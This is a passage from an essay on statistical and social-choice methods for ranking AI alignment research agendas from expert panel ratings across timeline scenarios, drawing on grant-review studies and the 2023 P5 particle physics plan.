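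That score may be too generous. People who know foundations well may have studied it because they already thought it promising, and others may have left it blank because they looked into it briefly and gave up on it. In the 2020 grant panel, judges missed ratings for reasons such as child care, so Pearce and Erosheva could reasonably leave the gaps out of the calculation. On an alignment panel, a blank may reflect a low opinion of the agenda, so the form should offer "I don't know enough" and "I know it and expect almost no benefit" as separate answers and count the second as a low rating.

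Conflicts of interest also produce blanks. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes a later grant panel, run by the same institute, where such conflicts left some ratings and rankings missing. Under Plackett-Luce's assumption about choices, these gaps don't distort the estimates for the proposals concerned, because the model still uses the judge's other comparisons and the other judges' rankings of the missing proposal.

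### Harsh and lenient raters

If everyone rates every agenda, a harsh panellist lowers all the means equally and can't change their order. If some panellists leave blanks, harshness can change the order. Suppose three generous panellists give interpretability 8 and oversight 9, while three harsh ones give oversight 5 and leave interpretability blank. Interpretability then averages 8 and oversight 7, although everyone who rated both put oversight higher.

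A statistical model can correct for this by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + quality of the agenda + leniency of the panellist + chance

Here the generous group rates oversight four points higher than the harsh group does. The model therefore estimates that the harsh group would have given interpretability about 4, which lowers interpretability's mean to 6 and puts oversight ahead.

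*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) develops a model of this kind for grant proposals. In simulations with ten assessors, 50 proposals and some missing scores, it reduced the typical error in a proposal's rank from about 2.1 places to 1.9. The gain is small, but the calculation requires no extra work from the panel.

The benefit can be even smaller. *Peer-review under review* (2018) analysed more than 140,000 grades that about 500 referees gave to applications for time on the European Southern Observatory's telescopes. Correcting for each referee's habits hardly changed which quarter of the list a proposal fell into, because referees disagreed about individual proposals much more than they differed in harshness.

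Corrections are more useful when each person rates only a few items. *Calibration with confidence* (2015) uses as a test case a university competition in which 11 assessors shared 43 proposals and each proposal received only two grades. The paper's method corrects for assessors' habits and gives more weight to grades they said they were confident in. Weighting by confidence is the riskier step for an alignment panel, since self-rated expertise didn't predict accuracy in the Great Barrier Reef study.

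Organisers should use the correction only to order agendas within a scenario. Someone who gives every agenda a low rating in a short-timeline scenario may think that no research would help much in so little time, rather than being a harsh rater.

### Voting for one's own agenda

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by ranking options dishonestly. This holds for any rule that picks a winner from rankings, as long as at least three options can win and no single person decides the result. Some rules make this easier than others.

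In the example, oversight wins the Borda count. The four people who favour evaluations could make evaluations win instead by answering E, F, I, O, which moves foundations up to second place and oversight down to last. The scores would then be 17 for evaluations, 16 for interpretability, 13 for oversight and 8 for foundations. Under pairwise majority, the same answers would leave the four with a winner they like less than oversight, because interpretability would now beat oversight by 6 to 3 and still beat evaluations.

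Mean ratings are the easiest to manipulate. If one oversight supporter lowers their rating for evaluations from 5 to 0, the mean for evaluations falls from 6.8 to 6.2, which puts oversight first. The median would stay at 5. Delphi makes this easier because panellists can work out from the feedback which rival agenda to mark down. A sudden 0 or 10 in the last round, without a new reason, is worth checking.

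Leaving out insiders' ratings of their own agendas stops them from raising those agendas directly, but they can still do so indirectly by giving competing agendas low ratings. So organisers should also recalculate the ordering without any ratings from an agenda's insiders. If the agenda then falls several places, the insiders may have been biased or may have known something the others didn't. Their rationales are the best evidence of which explanation is right.

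### Multiplying scores and weighting people

Multiplying average importance by average tractability, as the IAPS survey did, can give a high score to an agenda that nobody considers a good investment. Suppose half the panel gives an agenda 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and the other half gives it 1 and 5. Both averages are 3, so the agenda scores 9, although each person's ratings multiply to only 5. A rival that everyone rates 3 and 2.5 scores 7.5 and ranks lower. The organisers should multiply each person's ratings first and then average the products.

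The starting point of the scale also matters when two ratings are multiplied. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agenda rated 5 and 1 scores 5 and beats one rated 2 and 2, which scores 4. If the scale runs from 0 to 4 instead, the same answers give scores of 0 and 1, and the order reverses. Multiplication makes sense only if zero means no importance or no progress. Asking directly how much good an extra sum of money would do avoids both problems.

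Weighting people by expertise can also decide the result. If each of the four supporters of evaluations counts as one and a half people, they outvote the other five by 6 to 5, and evaluations move from third to first under pairwise majority. Someone who had seen the panel's answers could easily justify such a weight. Performance weights are harder to tailor this way, but they don't suit ratings of benefit.

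Unequal weights also reduce precision. If individual ratings vary equally, a weighted mean is about as precise as an ordinary mean of this many people:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

Giving two of nine panellists five times the weight of each of the others makes the result about as precise as one from five equally weighted people. Equal weights are the safest choice for the main ordering, with any weighted version published beside it.

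### Measuring uncertainty by resampling panellists

To see how much an ordering depends on who happened to join the panel, the organisers can draw a new panel of nine at random from the existing nine. They replace each person after drawing them, so some appear twice and others not at all. They then recalculate the ordering, repeat this a few thousand times and count how often each agenda takes each place. For the pairwise-majority ordering above, the results are:

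| Agenda | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Interpretability | 3% | 60% | 37% | 0% |
| Evaluations | 37% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Agent foundations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Evaluations come first if their supporters happen to form a majority and third otherwise. A funder who saw only their average place of 2.3 wouldn't know this.

Each draw has to keep all of a person's ratings together. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of unit can matter. They ranked 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects, with 100 variants of the prompt. When they treated every answer as separate evidence, the models had clearly different ranks. When they treated the subjects as the sample, the average scores were the same, but many of the ranks overlapped and any of three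 models could have been fourth. For an expert panel the natural unit is a person, or perhaps an organisation if colleagues tend to share opinions.

Resampling can't add opinions that nobody on the panel holds, so it gives foundations a 100% chance of coming last. But even if 28% of comparable experts ranked foundations higher, a random panel of nine would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

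Resampling the panel also works badly for near ties. If two agendas are equally good but one leads by chance in the actual panel, the resampled panels vary around that accidental lead and so overstate the evidence that one agenda is better. In *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) confirmed in simulations that an older method based on resampled ranks performs poorly when options are nearly tied. More elaborate statistics don't necessarily help. Chandra and Xie (2025) report in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* that the usual large-sample theory fails because ranks move in whole steps, and that Bayesian intervals for ranks can also miss the true rank too often.

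The better approach is to calculate intervals for the differences between agendas and derive the ranks from those. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe free software that does this. An agenda is clearly better than another if the whole interval for the difference between them is above zero. The rank interval then runs from

1 + number of agendas clearly better

to

*n* − number of agendas clearly worse

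The intervals for the differences must be wide enough that all of them are likely to contain the true differences at once. The software finds the necessary width by simulation. For nine panellists and six pairs, a cautious rule is to extend each interval about 3.5 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Here is the calculation for the mean ratings in the example:

| Difference | Mean | Standard error | Interval |
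|---|---|---|---|
| E − O | 0.4 | 0.82 | −2.4 to 3.3 |
| E − I | 1.0 | 0.96 | −2.3 to 4.3 |
| O − I | 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.5 to 1.6 |

All three intervals include zero, while the intervals against foundations do not. So evaluations, oversight and interpretability each have a rank interval of 1 to 3, and foundations ranks fourth.

### Why small panels give wide intervals

Even the 7-to-2 majority for oversight over interpretability is weak evidence. If experts in general were evenly split, a panel of nine would still favor oversight by at least 7 to 2 about 9% of the time. If the real split among experts is 7 to 2, a panel needs about 25 people for an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. If it is 5 to 4, the panel needs roughly 630 people, so an alignment panel is unlikely ever to settle a split that close.

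Real panels have the same difficulty. For the 2020 grant panel, Pearce and Erosheva calculated 90% intervals for each proposal's rank by resampling. Of the 18 proposals, the top two had intervals of 1 to 2, but one near the middle had an interval of 7 to 17. For the telescope panels, which had six referees each, *Peer-review under review* puts the typical uncertainty in rank at about 32% in the middle of the list and 8% at either end. Agendas in the middle often have close rivals both above and below, while those at the ends can move in only one direction.

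A model in the same paper predicts that two such panels would agree on only about 55% of the proposals in the top quarter, compared with 25% by chance. Heyard and colleagues cite an estimate that reliably detecting small differences between proposals would take at least 100 reviewers per proposal.

With a very large panel, even a trivial difference can become statistically clear. The organisers can set a margin in advance, perhaps half a point, and call one agenda better only if the whole interval for the difference is above that margin. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend such a margin for comparing language models, where a gap of less than two percentage points in accuracy may not matter in practice.

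### From intervals to tiers

The simple rule of putting agendas in the same tier whenever the data can't separate them can lead to contradictions. Suppose agendas A, B and C have means of 7.0, 6.5 and 6.0, and only gaps of at least 0.8 are clear. A would share a tier with B, and B with C, which would put A and C in the same tier even though A is clearly better than C.

A cautious rule draws a line between two tiers only if every agenda above the line is clearly better than every agenda below it. A, B and C then share a tier, with a note that A beats C. In the nine-person example, oversight, evaluations and interpretability form the top tier and foundations the bottom one. This rule rarely separates agendas wrongly, but on a list of ten it may leave eight in one tier, which doesn't help a funder much.

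Kline, Rose and Walters (2023), in *A Discrimination Report Card*, offer a way to accept more risk in return for more tiers. They graded 97 large American companies on racial discrimination, using an experiment that sent employers fictitious job applications. If *p* is the probability that A really is better than B, the value of putting A above B is

λ*p* − (1 − *p*)

A wrong order scores −1, a correct one scores λ, and a tie scores 0. Kline and colleagues set λ to 0.25, so a mistake loses four times what a correct order gains. Separating two companies is then worthwhile only if *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%. With several companies, the method looks for the set of tiers with the highest total score.

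Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, their main analysis produced only three grades. Adding information about each company's industry produced four, with about 5% of all pairs expected to be in the wrong order.

In the nine-person example, the resampling percentages can serve as rough values for *p*. Oversight beats interpretability in 97% of the resampled panels, so separating them is worth about 0.21. It beats evaluations in only 63%, so separating those two is worth about −0.21. Giving oversight its own tier would separate it from both, for a total of almost zero, which is a good reason to leave all three together.

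Tiers can also come directly from a model. The one in Pearce and Erosheva's *Bayesian Rank-Clustering* jointly estimates how good the options are and which ones tie, so the number of tiers doesn't have to be fixed in advance. They applied it to a survey in which 1,005 people in Britain ranked seven ways of tackling drug problems. Hunting down dealers came first on its own. Even with that many respondents, the model couldn't separate information campaigns from treating addicts, or funding research from legal penalties. The method also needs a prior assumption about how many tiers are likely, and with nine panellists that assumption could determine the result.

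A funder with a fixed budget mainly needs to know which agendas are near the cut-off. The software that Chetverikov and colleagues describe can list every agenda that might belong in, say, the top two. In the nine-person example, all three leading agendas are on that list.

Heyard and colleagues draw a provisional funding line at the last proposal the budget can cover. They fund proposals whose rank intervals are entirely above the line, reject those entirely below it, and suggest a lottery for the rest. In one medical panel with money for seven of 14 proposals, this meant funding five, rejecting five and drawing two of the remaining four at random. They used 50% intervals, a policy choice that kept the lottery small. With only ten agendas, a funder could instead give smaller grants to those near the line, or pay for further review of them before deciding.

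## Comparing and combining the orderings across scenarios

### Counting rank reversals

Ana and Ben, the two invented panellists who disagreed only about timelines, gave four agendas these ratings:

| Agenda | Short timeline | Long timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 4 (third) | 8 (first) |
| Scalable oversight | 7 (second) | 6 (third) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 8 (first) | 4 (fourth) |
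| Agent foundations | 2 (fourth) | 7 (second) |

Four agendas make six pairs. Interpretability beats agent foundations in both scenarios, while the other five pairs swap places. *Kendall's tau* turns this count into a number between 1 (identical orderings) and −1 (opposite orderings):

tau = (pairs in the same order − reversed pairs) ÷ all pairs

Here it is (1 − 5) ÷ 6 = −0.67. Two agendas that share a tier in either scenario have no order to compare, so the organisers should leave out such pairs and report how many they excluded.

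With ten agendas, one swap between neighbours gives a tau of 0.96 whether it involves first and second place or ninth and tenth. But a funder who can afford three agendas mostly cares about which agendas enter or leave the top three, so the organisers should list those by name.

Many reversals between scenarios are noise. If different people rank the agendas in each scenario, two equally good agendas will swap places about half the time. Five such agendas make ten pairs, so about five reversals would appear even if the scenario made no difference. Using the same people for both scenarios reduces this number, because their tastes carry over, but some false reversals will remain.

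A reversal is real only if each agenda is clearly ahead in one of the two scenarios, and a change in the gap between them isn't enough to show that. Suppose evaluations lead oversight by 1.0 point for a short timeline and trail it by 0.2 for a long one, and each figure has a standard error of 0.3. The gap has clearly changed, but oversight's 0.2-point lead could easily be chance. The organisers can say that evaluations are better if the timeline is short and that the two are about equal if it is long.

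To test how much the scenario changes the whole ordering, analysts can split the panel randomly in half and calculate Kendall's tau twice, first between the two halves' short-timeline orderings, then between one half's short-timeline ordering and the other half's long-timeline ordering. If the two values average 0.55 and 0.50 over many splits, changing the scenario affects the ordering hardly more than changing the people does, whereas a second value of −0.10 would show a large effect. Experts may anchor on their answers for an earlier scenario, which can hide real reversals, so the comparison is worth repeating with only the answers each expert gave for the first scenario they ranked.

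### Agendas that do well everywhere

An agenda in the top tier of every scenario is the easiest to recommend. The case for an agenda that reaches the top tier in only one scenario depends on that scenario occurring, but the agenda may still be a good choice.

A measure of robustness should account for how high an agenda's ratings are as well as how much they vary, because an agenda that gets a 2 in every scenario is steady but nearly useless. Stewart and colleagues illustrate a subtler problem with relying on low variation, using two options that each score 0 or 1 on two criteria. The first option fails on both criteria in one scenario and succeeds on both in the other. The second option succeeds on one criterion and fails on the other in each scenario. With equal weights, the second option scores 0.5 in both scenarios and looks steadier. But if the criteria represent the interests of two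 groups, the second option always leaves one group with nothing, while the first treats them equally in both scenarios, so a reasonable person could choose either.

In alignment, the two criteria might be protection against AI takeover and protection against misuse. If the organisers add them together before comparing scenarios, a funder can't see when an agenda protects against only one of these dangers.

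Stewart and colleagues treat each combination of a criterion and a scenario as a separate "metacriterion". They weight each metacriterion by asking how much it would matter to move from the worst option to the best on that criterion in that scenario. Their example compares three farming policies on three criteria, in four scenarios that vary rainfall and the side effects of genetically modified crops. Using made-up judgments, they score modified crops at 57.5 points out of 100, no change at 51.4 and hardier crops at 47.2. Modified crops come first, despite being the most expensive policy in every scenario, because food production carries more than half of the weight.

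This kind of weighting can make scores comparable across scenarios when a panel gave 10 to the best agenda in each one, since a 10 then means different amounts of good in different scenarios. But people asked how much a scenario "matters" may include how likely they think it is. If the funder also multiplies by a probability, they count likelihood twice.

### Why ranks can't be weighted

Suppose a funder gives the short timeline a 40% chance, and the panel rates two agendas as follows:

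| | Short timeline | Long timeline | Weighted rating | Weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda C | 9 (first) | 5 (second) | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| Agenda D | 3 (second) | 6 (first) | 4.8 | 1.4 |

D has the better average rank, but C would do more good. C is far ahead in one scenario and slightly behind in the other, yet each gap is one place in the rankings. Averaging ranks also gives a scenario in which no agenda helps much the same influence as one in which the choice of agenda is crucial. Borda points are calculated from ranks, so they have the same problems.

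With ratings on a common scale, a funder doesn't need a precise probability. If *p* is the chance of a short timeline, Ana and Ben's ratings give these overall values:

- interpretability: 8 − 4*p*
- scalable oversight: 6 + *p*
- evaluations: 4 + 4*p*

Interpretability is best if *p*, the probability of the short timeline, is below 40%, oversight if it is between 40% and 67%, and evaluations if it is higher. Agent foundations is not best at any value of *p*. Two funders who put *p* at 45% and 60% can therefore both fund oversight.

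### How much timeline forecasts differ

Experts' probabilities for a short timeline may well span all three of those ranges. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports even later dates from a panel in April and May 2026.

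| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Median superforecaster | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens this century |
| Median expert on the same panel | The same | 2050, if it happens this century |

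These forecasts are about different events, so some of the disagreement is only apparent. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg puts AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years after minimal AGI. Someone could accept his 65% and still expect full automation in 2040. The superforecasters' median probability that their milestone would ever happen was 80%, so the date by which they think it more likely than not is probably later than 2047. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, uses another milestone, AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

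The organisers shouldn't use a published forecast as a scenario's weight unless the forecast and the scenario use the same milestones. It is safer to ask panellists or the funder how likely each scenario is as written. The scenarios must not overlap, and the weights should add up to 100%, which usually requires an extra category for futures that none of the scenarios describes.

Experts differ a lot even about the same event. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato, 2022) points out that "objective" probabilities may not exist for one-off events far in the future. Some of the disagreement between experts may therefore be reasonable.

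The weights also go out of date quickly. According to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*, Legg was still comfortable with 50% in September 2026, and the 65% estimate came about two months later. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast from 5–10 years in December 2025 to 2–3 years by October 2026. Forecasts can move both ways. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. If the organisers keep the weights separate from the conditional ratings, a funder can update the weights without a new panel.

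### When averaging reverses a unanimous preference

Suppose a panel splits evenly into two camps. Camp A thinks the timeline will probably be short and that agenda X is useful only if it is. Camp B thinks the timeline will probably be long and that X is useful only in that case. Both camps rate agenda Y at 6 in both scenarios.

| | Chance of a short timeline | X, short | X, long | X overall | Y overall |
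|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Camp B | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Calculated from the averages | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

Every panellist expects X to do more good than Y. But if the organisers average the probabilities and the ratings separately and then combine them, X gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, and Y ranks higher.

The same problem came up with panellists' readings of a scenario, where it made a difference of 0.3 points. Here it makes a difference of 3. For each scenario,

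average of (probability × value) = average probability × average value + covariance

The covariance is positive when people who think a scenario is likely also tend to think X is useful in it. Here it is 1.5 for each scenario, which accounts for the missing 3 points. Agent foundations could show a milder form of this pattern, with support from both people who expect AI systems to finish the theory soon and people who expect humans to have decades to do it.

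Which number a funder should use depends on whether the camp that is right about timelines is also right about X. If one camp is right about both, X is worth 8, whichever camp it is. If camp A is right about timelines and camp B is right about X, X is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the reverse case also gives 2. If all four combinations are equally likely, X is worth (8 + 2 + 2 + 8) ÷ 4 = 5. Being good at forecasting AI progress doesn't guarantee good judgment about research, so 5 seems closer to the truth unless the rationales link the two opinions.

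The unanimous preference for X also disappears when everyone has to use the same probability for the short timeline. If the funder sets it at 50%, both camps value X at 5 and prefer Y. At 90%, camp A values X at 9 and camp B values it at 1.

### Whether agreement for opposite reasons deserves respect

A better formula can't remove the conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that pool members' beliefs and values separately, then choose the option with the highest expected value. They required the group to accept any belief that all its members share, and never to choose one option when everyone prefers another. They proved that a group can meet these conditions only if its beliefs always match those of one particular member.

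*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reached a similar result without requiring the group to pool probabilities and values separately. The group only has to follow the same rules of rational choice as its members and respect their unanimous preferences. If the members' probabilities and values are different enough, the group has to adopt either one member's probabilities or one member's values. Under a slightly stronger unanimity condition, even doing that doesn't meet the requirements.

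Averaging each panellist's overall score preserves unanimity, so X scores 8. But the panel's scores don't come from a single probability and set of values. If new evidence makes a short timeline more likely, the organisers can't update the panel's 8 directly and have to go back to each person's answers.

Perhaps the unanimity condition is the mistake. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015, written in 1997) imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some dislike their country's traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others cherish that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge once the citizens agree. Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't base its case on this agreement, because preferences matter to an outside observer only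 through the reasons behind them, and here the reasons conflict.

One could object that refusing the bridge would override every citizen, since each has thought it through and wants it. This objection is serious when people are deciding about their own lives, and Mongin treats the authority of a democratic vote as a separate matter. The objection is much weaker for an expert panel, because a funder wants to know what would work, and the two camps can't both be right about when X is useful.

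That doesn't mean Y should win, because on Mongin's account the conflicting reasons leave the observer without a verdict. There is, however, a principled case for the calculation that favours Y. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to respect unanimity only in choices where people agree about the relevant probabilities, and from this they derive the rule of averaging beliefs and values separately. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to learn from evidence in the standard Bayesian way, and finds that the group must then average beliefs geometrically. For probabilities of 90% and 20%, this gives 60% instead of the arithmetic mean of 55%. For the two camps it still gives 50%, so X still scores 5.

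Even agreement for the same reason can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back, without seeing each other's draw. Only about 1% of the balls are white. Both people say that the number of white balls drawn is almost certainly odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer can infer that both did and that the total is two. Averaging their probabilities would give an even total a 1% chance, when it is certain. The two would have worked this out themselves if they had heard each other's answers, which is a good argument for showing panellists each other's reasons before pooling anything.

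The panel should calculate the overall scores both ways. If X comes out ahead in only one calculation, the funder should treat its ranking as disputed and look for evidence about whether X would help if the timeline is short. A small grant to study that question would be easier to justify than a large grant for X.

### Choosing without exact probabilities

A funder who distrusts all the probabilities can look at *regret*, the difference between an agenda's rating and the best rating in the same scenario. Ana and Ben's ratings give:

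| Agenda | Regret, short | Regret, long | Largest regret | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluations | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Oversight has the smallest worst-case regret and the highest worst-case rating. It is also the only agenda rated at least 5 in both scenarios, though three would pass a threshold of 4 and none would pass a threshold of 7. A threshold is easy to explain, but the organisers should set it before they see the ratings.

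Regret has two weaknesses. It gives a scenario with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 60% chance, and it depends on which agendas are on the list. If the panel added an agenda rated 0 for a short timeline and 10 for a long one, oversight's largest regret would rise to 4, tying it with interpretability, even though the panel's ratings of both had stayed the same.

Ram, Montibeller and Morton (2011), in *Extending the use of scenario planning and MCDA*, prefer regret to a weighted average because it keeps the differences between scenarios visible. (MCDA, or multi-criteria decision analysis, scores options against several aims.) They tried it on food security in Trinidad and Tobago, where one agriculture expert judged five policies in 12 scenarios. They converted the regrets into equivalent costs.

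A later simulation makes regret look less attractive for a small panel. Ram (2012), in *Extending the combined use of Scenarios and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, compared the choices produced by several rules with the choice that complete information would support. Most rules fell short by similar, fairly small amounts, but regret suited only strongly risk-averse people who had a large set of scenarios. With few scenarios, which is what an alignment panel will usually have, a plain average and a rule that gives the worst case extra weight both did better. Ram acknowledges that the test favours averages, because the ideal choice was itself based on a weighted average.

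Funders can also use rough scenario probabilities to choose a whole portfolio. *Scenario-based portfolio model for building robust and proactive strategies* (Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and colleagues, 2018) discards any portfolio that another one matches or beats for every probability in the range the decision-makers accept. An action is *core* if it appears in all the remaining portfolios, *borderline* if in only some and *exterior* if in none.

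Suppose a funder can support two of Ana and Ben's four agendas, and puts the probability of the short timeline between 30% and 60%. If the benefits of the two agendas add up, only two pairs remain candidates: oversight with interpretability, and oversight with evaluations. Oversight is therefore core, interpretability and evaluations are borderline, and agent foundations is exterior. The funder can commit to oversight immediately and spend any further effort on choosing between interpretability and evaluations.

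Vilkkumaa and colleagues used the method with Nordic steel and engineering companies that were planning a shared data platform. The companies' research leaders considered 23 actions in three scenarios. They disagreed about which scenario was most likely, so the model included only a 10% minimum probability for each scenario and a few statements about how certain actions would change the odds. The method narrowed the 390,656 possible portfolios of up to seven actions to 36. The managers decided to start on the core actions immediately and make small initial investments in the borderline ones.

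Those statements about changing the odds of a scenario matter for alignment too, because better ways to verify that countries are keeping an agreement might make them more willing to halt AI development. Ratings within a scenario don't include that benefit, since they take the scenario as given. In the steel case, including such effects moved one action, finding partners, from core to borderline when the limit was between 7 and 15 actions.

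### The case for not combining

The organisers may not need to combine the orderings. Stewart and colleagues accept that it is sometimes enough to show decision-makers the results for each scenario and let them judge. Funders assign different probabilities to the scenarios, so one combined list will suit few of them. A combined list also has the same drawbacks as asking for a single overall ranking.

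Ram and colleagues add that weighting scenarios violates scenario planning's assumption that every future is equally likely. This argument is weak, because equally likely futures would get equal weights. Vilkkumaa and colleagues cite the opposite view, that anyone who uses scenarios to make a choice is at least implicitly judging how likely they are. People who avoid stating probabilities tend to drift towards the scenarios they find attractive and may neglect plausible ones they dislike.

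Several orderings may also be harder to use than one, though an experiment in Ram's thesis is a little reassuring. Ram gave 78 students a career choice to analyse, with no scenarios, four brief ones or four longer narratives. Students with scenarios spent about 23 minutes judging the options, not counting reading time, while those without spent 31. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the process, though the narratives may have made it slightly harder to think of ways to improve the options. The experiment was small and didn't test whether anyone chose better, and a career choice is much simpler than a research budget.

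On balance, the organisers should keep the orderings separate and report the probabilities at which the best agenda changes. They can produce a combined list for a particular funder if that funder supplies the weights. For example, based on Ana and Ben's ratings, a funder who gives the short timeline a 45% probability would choose oversight, and would know to switch to evaluations if that estimate rose above 67%.

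## Publishing the orderings so that others can use and check them

### How American physicists published priorities for three budgets

Organisers who keep the orderings separate have to publish several lists and make clear which assumption goes with each. American particle physicists did something similar in 2023, with budgets as their scenarios. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5), which had about 30 members, wrote a ten-year plan for the Department of Energy (DOE) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which fund the field.

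P5's *Budgetary Considerations* describes two of the budgets. In the baseline, funding gets an initial boost and then grows by 3% a year, in line with assumed inflation. In the less favourable budget, it grows by 2% a year, so it buys less over time. A third budget was specified only as "more". According to the *Public Meeting Minutes* (2023) of HEPAP, the advisory panel that had to approve the plan, someone asked how much more. P5's chair, Hitoshi Murayama, replied that P5 had no concrete figure to work with and had written a menu of options instead.

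P5's *Report of the 2023 Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel* (2023) puts 18 construction projects in one table. These are ten of them:

| Project | Less favourable | Baseline | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMB-S4, telescopes to study the oldest light in the universe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large dark-matter detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Third far detector for DUNE, a neutrino experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
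| MIRT, an accelerator upgrade to strengthen DUNE's beam | R&D only | Yes | Yes |
| Higgs factory (a collider to study the Higgs boson) abroad | Delayed | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth far detector for DUNE | R&D only | R&D only | Yes |
| Spec-S5, a survey to study dark energy | R&D only | R&D only | Yes |
| A second large dark-matter detector | No | No | Yes |
| Mu2e-II, a search for muons turning into electrons | R&D only | R&D only | R&D only |
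| Higgs factory in the United States | No | No | No |

The format is easy to read, but a "yes" may not show a large change. For example, under the less favourable budget, the United States would support the first dark-matter detector at less than half the level, and only if another country hosted it.

P5 also gave a reason for each hard choice, so a funder can see what would change the entry. An American Higgs factory would need an overall budget several times larger. Spec-S5 needed a more mature design and cost estimate as well as more money. Mu2e-II should wait for results from the experiment it would follow. Two smaller projects depended on construction work that CERN, the European laboratory, had not yet committed to.

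Under the tighter budget, P5 would also reverse the order of two projects, adding DUNE's third far detector before carrying out MIRT instead of after. Either project would eventually give DUNE the same amount of data from its beam, but the detector can also study neutrinos from exploding stars, and P5 thought it more likely to attract international support. Fermilab, the laboratory that produces the beam, could still add MIRT later. The table doesn't show the preferred order, because both projects get a "yes" under the baseline budget. An alignment panel should therefore publish each scenario's ordering as well as any list of what to fund.

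### What funders did with the plan

P5's highest priority under every budget was to finish projects already under way, and DOE has largely followed this. The new projects have done much worse. P5 ranked five of them: CMB-S4, the second phase of DUNE, a Higgs factory abroad, a dark-matter detector, and IceCube-Gen2 (a larger neutrino detector at the South Pole).

*HEP to DPF* (Rameika, 2026), a DOE status report, describes what has happened to each project. DOE and NSF have ended CMB-S4 and are supporting a modest upgrade to existing South Pole telescopes instead. DOE won't consider starting DUNE's second phase until the first is nearly complete, after 2030–31. It has paused the dark-matter detector and isn't involved in IceCube-Gen2. It hasn't yet decided how much it can contribute to a Higgs factory.

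This is partly due to a lack of money. Even the less favourable scenario assumed growth of 2% a year, but the budget fell by about 2% between the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Rameika expects existing projects to use up all the available money for the next five years. Procario (2024), in *DOE-HEP Response to P5*, had already calculated that P5's proposed increases for small experiments, theory and technology came to 11% of the budget at the time, and called an increase of that size very unlikely.

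CMB-S4 was P5's top-ranked new project and got a "yes" under every budget, but it needed telescopes at the South Pole. A HEPAP member raised this dependence before the vote, and Murayama acknowledged the risk. Five months later, Seidel, Murayama and Heeger (2024) described infrastructure at the Pole as the apparent obstacle, citing the retirement of cargo planes and the need for power.

The scenarios varied only the budget, and CMB-S4 was robust to those changes. An alignment agenda could likewise do well in every scenario and still fail because of something the scenarios didn't vary. For example, interpretability might reach the top tier for every timeline but depend on companies letting outside researchers examine their best models. Organisers should publish any such dependency beside the agenda's rating.

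Budgets are much easier to use as scenarios than timelines or threat models. The government sets a budget every year, so physicists soon learn which scenario's column applies. By May 2024, Seidel and colleagues already thought that the less favourable scenario looked likely. An alignment funder, however, may have to spend its money while experts still disagree about which scenario applies.

Choosing the wrong column also does less damage in P5's table than in a ranking of alignment agendas. A larger budget never turns a "yes" into a "no", so a physicist who was too optimistic mostly has to delay or shrink some projects. But a longer timeline can move an alignment agenda from first place to last, so a funder who guessed wrong may have paid for the wrong research altogether.

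### What to publish

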